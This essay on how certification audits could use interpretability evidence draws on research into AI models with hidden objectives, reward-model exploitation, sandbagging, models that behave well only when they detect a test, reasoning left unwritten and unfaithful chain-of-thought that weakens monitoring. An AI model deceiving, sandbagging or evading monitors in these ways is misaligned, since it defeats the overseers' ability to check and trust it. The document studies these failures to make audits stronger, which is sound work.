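Certifiers and their customers talk mainly about governance. When BSI received its American accreditation, Linda Moon, its director of global quality and accreditation, spoke of the need for "robust governance, transparency, and trust". Alexandru Voica of the video company Synthesia told CEPA that standards had given the company structure for managing risk, data security and privacy. These are reasonable things to want from a management standard, but a buyer cannot tell from them whether an auditor would know what to do with the district finding.

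### Getting access without handing over the model

A supplier has a legitimate reason to keep its weights secret, since anyone who copied them would have the product, but an auditor doesn't need to take a copy. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certifier and the client to agree on safeguards for trade secrets and on the "technical means and infrastructures" to be used, so they could agree to run the analysis on the supplier's own computers.

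For the loan network, the auditor could choose the 1,000 applications and keep them secret until the day of the test. The supplier's engineers would switch off the district feature while an outside expert watched. The auditor would also name several other features for them to switch off, to check whether switching off any feature changes a similar number of decisions. She would take away the decisions and the test records, but not the weights.

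The supplier could still cheat by running a different network from the one in use. To detect this, the auditor could compare the tested network's unaltered decisions with those in the bank's records, and check a cryptographic fingerprint of its weights against the version in use. None of this would be unusual in a security audit, but it would cost more than reading a manual, and the present texts don't require it, so somebody would have to ask for it.

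## Whether interpretability methods are reliable enough to serve as evidence

An auditor who watches the supplier's engineers switch off the district feature can confirm that they ran the experiment honestly, but not that the experiment was a good test. Laboratories that measure lead in drinking water have to justify their methods too, and accreditors judge the laboratories against ISO/IEC's *General requirements for the competence of testing and calibration laboratories* (2017), known as ISO/IEC 17025.

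### What a testing laboratory has to show

LIMSWiki's *ISO/IEC 17025* lists clauses on staff (6.2), on selecting, verifying and validating methods (7.2), and on measurement uncertainty (7.6). Validating a method means showing that it is good enough for a particular use. A laboratory must validate any method it invented and any standard method it puts to a new use. None of the AI standards covered so far sets out a test procedure for a network's internals, so a laboratory would have to validate whichever method it chose.

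| Criterion | What it means for the switching-off experiment |
|---|---|
| Validation for the purpose | Does a change in decisions show that the network was using the applicant's district? |
| Repeatability | Would a second run find the same feature and the same number of changed decisions? |
| Known error | How often does the method miss a real influence, or report one that isn't there? |
| Competent staff | Who can run the experiment, and how did the laboratory check their skill? |

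Strictly, repeatability concerns tests by the same laboratory under the same conditions, while reproducibility concerns tests by different laboratories. ISO/IEC cover reproducibility through interlaboratory comparisons, in which several laboratories test the same item.

A laboratory can measure an interpretability method's error rate only on networks whose workings it already knows. Suppose, for illustration, that it builds 200 networks to assess loan applications, and half of them use the applicant's district. The method detects the district in 80 of the 100 networks that use it and wrongly reports it in 10 of the 100 that do not. If only one in ten networks on the market uses the district, then at these rates the method will correctly report it in 80 of every 1,000 networks and wrongly report it in 90.

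### Audits of models with a planted secret

Researchers have run similar trials, called auditing games, on language models. One group trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and others try to find it.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model's hidden objective was to do whatever it predicted these programs would rate highly. Four teams who did not know the objective then examined the model for anything worrying. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts and read the replies, and it did not find the objective.

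The successful teams searched the training data, provoked the model into odd behaviour, and used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope each feature has a single meaning.

The game's result is good evidence that auditors need more than chat access to a model. It is weaker evidence for interpretability methods, because the three successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, and reading the data may have been enough. The game also used only one model, which did have a hidden objective, so it could not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model without one.

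In a later auditing game, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluated ten ways of detecting sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, only some of which underperformed. A second team studied the models' answers and internals and tried training them further, but could not reliably tell which were sandbagging. Further training on a single correct answer did bring out a sandbagging model's full ability, but it could also improve an honest model. An auditor who treated any improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore accuse innocent suppliers.

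Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. This helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had planted during the retraining. They also tested methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity, and most seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it. When a supplier claims that its model has "unlearned" something, an auditor would want to check that claim inside the model. But the comparison requires an original version, which a bank's network doesn't have if the supplier trained it from scratch.

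In May 2026, Jordan Taylor of the UK AISI gave a personal view that people can usually find a hidden goal that somebody designed into a model, at least if the model is aware of it, for example with techniques that examine the model's internals. Taylor added that people may be playing on "easy-mode" today, because oversight could get much harder as models become better at subversion, more aware of their situation, and able to do tasks humans struggle to understand.

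Auditing games also provide some evidence of competence. Laboratories already use proficiency tests, in which an organiser sends out samples whose contents it knows and compares the answers. An auditing game tests a team and its tools together in the same way, and seems a better check on an interpretability specialist than years of experience.

### What developers do with findings about internals

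Developers have started to use interpretability findings in their own safety assessments. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), the testing report published with the model, Anthropic reported that the model often recognised when it was being tested. It may therefore have behaved well only because it noticed the test, and its answers alone could not have shown whether this was so. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with that recognition and reran the tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

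By late 2026 Anthropic was also using interpretability to investigate incidents. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) cites the company's inquiries into cyber attacks by its models on real systems, and says such inquiries often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey also cites the finding, in the system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This gives assessors more reason to study the model's internals, but does not make the methods for doing so more accurate.

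All of this is first-party evidence. The developer chose the method, ran it and wrote the report, and outsiders without the weights cannot repeat the experiment. The evidence shows that the methods are useful to people who know the model well, which is a lower standard than ISO/IEC 17025 sets.

### How often a method gives an answer

Anthropic's researchers use attribution graphs to work out how a model produced one output. They replace parts of the model with a stand-in built from features that people can interpret, then graph which words and features strengthened or weakened which others on the way to the output. The stand-in can differ from the real model, so they check the graph by changing features in the real model. In one check, they swapped the features for Texas with those for California.

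*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even in these the graphs captured only part of what the model was doing.

If an auditor picked 100 of the hiring tool's rankings at random, a method with this success rate would explain about 25 of them. That might be enough to find a fault, since one good example can reveal a bad rule, but not to give every applicant a reason. If the supplier picked the examples, it could present 25 convincing graphs and omit the other 75 cases, so the auditor should choose the cases and the report should include the number of failures. The figure comes from early 2025 and newer tools may do better, but a supplier who claims this should be able to support it with the same kind of count.

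In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team compared sparse autoencoders with a much simpler method, the linear probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity using labelled examples. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect. Probes limited to a few sparse autoencoder features did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts.

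The team then gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a wider move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards specific problems where progress can be measured. Shone and Dunlap found a similar pattern with neurons, which detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

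These results count against sparse autoencoders but not against using a model's internals as evidence, because probes use internals too. A probe is fairly easy to validate, since the laboratory can test it on labelled examples held back from training and count the mistakes. But a probe shows only that information is present, so an auditor who used one to read the applicant's district from the loan network's activity would still have to test whether the district affected any decision.

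### Several explanations of one behaviour

A list of features does not show how a model combines them, so researchers look for circuits, small parts of the network that each carry out a particular behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes circuits as a way to make explicit how a model's components interact.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated whether a behaviour has only one circuit. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and returns 1 if exactly one input is 1. A program could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check for "1 then 0" and "0 then 1" separately.

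The network was small enough for the researchers to test every possible circuit by removing everything else and running what was left. They found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed the logic gates (such as AND and OR) that its activity could represent. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543 across all 85.

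They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where changing an intermediate value had exactly the effect the algorithm predicted. This is a stricter, causal test, and 159 matches passed it perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

The problem worsened in larger networks, where increasing the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had just one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, up to about four functions.

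Méloux and colleagues say the problem may not carry over from toy networks to language models, which are very different, but they argue that anyone who expects it to disappear at larger scales should show why. They also question whether explanations need to be unique, since an explanation that predicts what the network will do, or lets people control it, may be good enough.

When several circuits fit a network's behaviour, how much this matters to an auditor depends on the claim. "With this feature off, the network approves 110 applicants whom it had rejected" remains true however many circuits fit. "The network works out the district, looks up its default rate and then adjusts the score" is much easier to challenge, because a different explanation might pass all the same checks. The narrower claim would satisfy TS 6254's definition of a rationale, which requires only one or more causes.

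### Whether a second run finds the same circuit

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) tested repeatability more directly. It used three small language models, the largest with about a billion parameters, and three standard tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

The methods studied score each connection in the network by its causal importance. In principle, a researcher runs the network on a normal input, gives one connection the value it would have had on an altered input, and measures how much the output changes. Doing this for every connection is very slow, so most researchers estimate the scores with a faster approximation. They then average the scores over many inputs and keep the highest-scoring connections as the circuit.

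To see how much the result depended on the examples, Méloux and colleagues made 100 new sets by drawing at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and searched for the circuit again each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index:

*J* = (connections in both circuits) ÷ (connections in at least one of them).

An index of 1 means the circuits are identical. Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.561 share about 72% of their connections. The table also shows circuit error, which is how often a circuit running alone gives a different answer from the full model.

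| What changed between runs | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples redrawn from the same set | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| A new set of examples of the same kind | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Reworded prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Changing the method's settings could alter the results even more. In one task, a model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Méloux and colleagues changed how they combined the scores and what they replaced each value with. The two settings produced circuits of 28 and 10 connections, with an overlap of 0.086, which works out to 3 shared connections. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's about one time in five, so an auditor who checked only the outputs would have had no reason to prefer either circuit.

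Some of this variation is real. Even with the slow, exact calculation, a connection's importance typically varied from input to input by about half its average. With the approximation, the variation often exceeded the average. A laboratory could remove the extra noise by running the exact calculation, but a connection would still matter for some inputs and hardly at all for others. In the loan network, that remaining variation may be what the auditor wants to know about. Finding that a district feature matters only for applicants near the cut-off is more useful than knowing its average effect on all applicants.

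Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn sets. They call the figure tentative and say that a principled threshold needs wider discussion. They also note that their index counts every connection equally, so a circuit's core could be stable while its outer connections change.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) proposes a way to guarantee that a circuit will remain stable under small changes in the examples. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a revision of a popular method that produced circuits at least as stable and as faithful as the original's. Its experiments also used a separate search for each prompt template, because different templates activate different circuits. If an earlier study mixed templates, part of the apparent instability may have come from averaging over several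 mechanisms.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation. If so, counting shared connections exaggerates the disagreement between circuits. Two laboratories might draw different circuits for the loan network and still agree on which applicants it would approve with the district information removed. I think agreement on such predictions is the kind worth testing.

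### Reading single neurons

A neuron in a language model reacts to certain patterns in its input and adds a fixed contribution, scaled by the strength of the reaction, to the information that later layers use. Work from 2026 suggests researchers gave up on neurons too early. For years, most had believed that a typical neuron mixed unrelated concepts, which is why they built sparse autoencoders.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published in October by the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative reactions separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. The figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak a reaction can be and still count.

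Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They read the contributions with a lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of what activates that neuron does not mention "John", so an auditor who relied on that description would miss what the neuron does.

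Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that a neuron reacted to from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is a fairly easy comparison, but a laboratory could still report this kind of figure. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in part of the model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

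That study covered one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured 23 models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or part of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Each neuron may be easy to read, but 286,000 are too many to read by hand. The reply doesn't test the 90% figure, but inneratom-ai plans to test it next.

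Neurons suit repeatable tests mainly because they are already part of the model. Two laboratories with the same weights can both look up neuron 2,760 in layer 28 and record the same activity, apart from tiny numerical differences. If they each trained a sparse autoencoder, they would probably get different lists of features, and each would have to validate its autoencoder as well as its findings. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) found that circuits can be as compact in neurons as in the features of sparse autoencoders.

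Two laboratories could still describe the same neuron differently. Cammarata is "somewhat against" standardising measurements across neurons, because each has its own natural range. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If the loan network spread its knowledge of districts over 50 neurons, switching off any one of them might change no decisions, and a careless laboratory would report that the district had no effect. A test method would therefore need to specify how to choose a group of neurons, and that requires some of the judgement that using neurons seemed to avoid.

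### The tools assessors use now

Assessors who reject evidence from internals have to rely on something else, and the alternatives have problems of their own.

Feature-attribution methods, such as LIME, score each input for its influence on a decision. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, applied six of these methods to the same models and found that the results often differed on which inputs mattered most, in what order, and even whether an input had raised or lowered the model's output. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 84% had encountered such disagreements at work, and many resolved them with rules of thumb or by picking a favourite method. A bank could therefore run several tools on a rejected application and send the applicant whichever explanation reflected best on the bank.

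Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an assessor can read it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether that reasoning was faithful. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model had evidently used it, so faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

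Those models are old now, but the design suits laboratory tests because the experimenters know the true cause in advance. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) still recommends reading models' reasoning alongside other safeguards, but warns that this misses some misbehaviour and that changes in how developers build models could make the reasoning less informative. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

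Tests with altered inputs, such as the postcode swap, are more reliable evidence because another assessor can repeat them exactly. For a network with a few dozen inputs, they may be all the evidence an auditor needs. They work less well when the auditor doesn't know which inputs to alter, as with the employer and bank branch that revealed the district, or when a model behaves differently because it detects the test. Examining the model's internals is most useful in these cases.

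### Standardising a method now, or waiting

One reason to start now is that a standard could remove some of the variation in results. The two circuits with only 3 connections in common came from the same model and the same task, and differed because the researchers had changed two settings. A standard that fixed the examples, the way of combining scores and the replacement values would prevent a supplier from trying different settings until it found a flattering circuit. Developers are also already publishing findings about model internals in formats they choose themselves. A Technical Specification is meant for subjects that are still developing, so one could be published without claiming that the science is finished.

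People who would rather wait can reply that agreement between laboratories does not show that a result is accurate. If every laboratory uses the same settings, they will all find the same circuit, even if it is the wrong one. The XOR experiments support this objection, since dozens of circuits passed a perfect test.

Interpretability research also changes faster than committees can write standards. TS 6254 took more than four years from project start to publication. A committee that had chosen sparse autoencoders in 2024 would have seen Google DeepMind give them lower priority in 2025, and Goodfire and Anthropic researchers return to neurons in 2026. Publishing an official test would also let a supplier train its network until the test found nothing, even though the district could still influence the network's output.

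A standard could avoid most of this by specifying how to test a method instead of which method to use. This is the distinction between performance and design standards that Carnahan and Phelps draw for water pipes. For claims that a particular factor affected decisions, such a document might require a laboratory to:

- try its method on networks with a known, planted influence and on networks without one, and publish both error rates
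- run the method on a network with random weights, as a chemist runs a blank sample, to see whether it "finds" something where nobody has taught the network anything
- let the auditor choose the cases, and count those in which the method gave no answer
- repeat the analysis with redrawn examples and other reasonable settings, and report how much the conclusion changes
- state exactly what it replaced a feature or neuron with, since setting it to zero and setting it to its average can give different results

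A laboratory could meet these requirements with probes, neurons or a technique that nobody has invented yet.

The weak point of this plan is that a planted influence may be easier to find than one a network learned by itself, in which case the published error rates would be too low. The organisers could reduce this problem by planting influences in several ways, including through biased training data, which is how a real loan network would acquire one. They could not remove the problem entirely, and a certificate would have to include that caveat.

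On present evidence, it seems worth drafting a standard test procedure for narrow causal claims, which an experimenter can check by changing one thing and counting how many decisions change. A committee couldn't yet set a pass mark for claims to have found the whole mechanism behind a behaviour, because researchers don't agree on how to tell when two circuits are the same.
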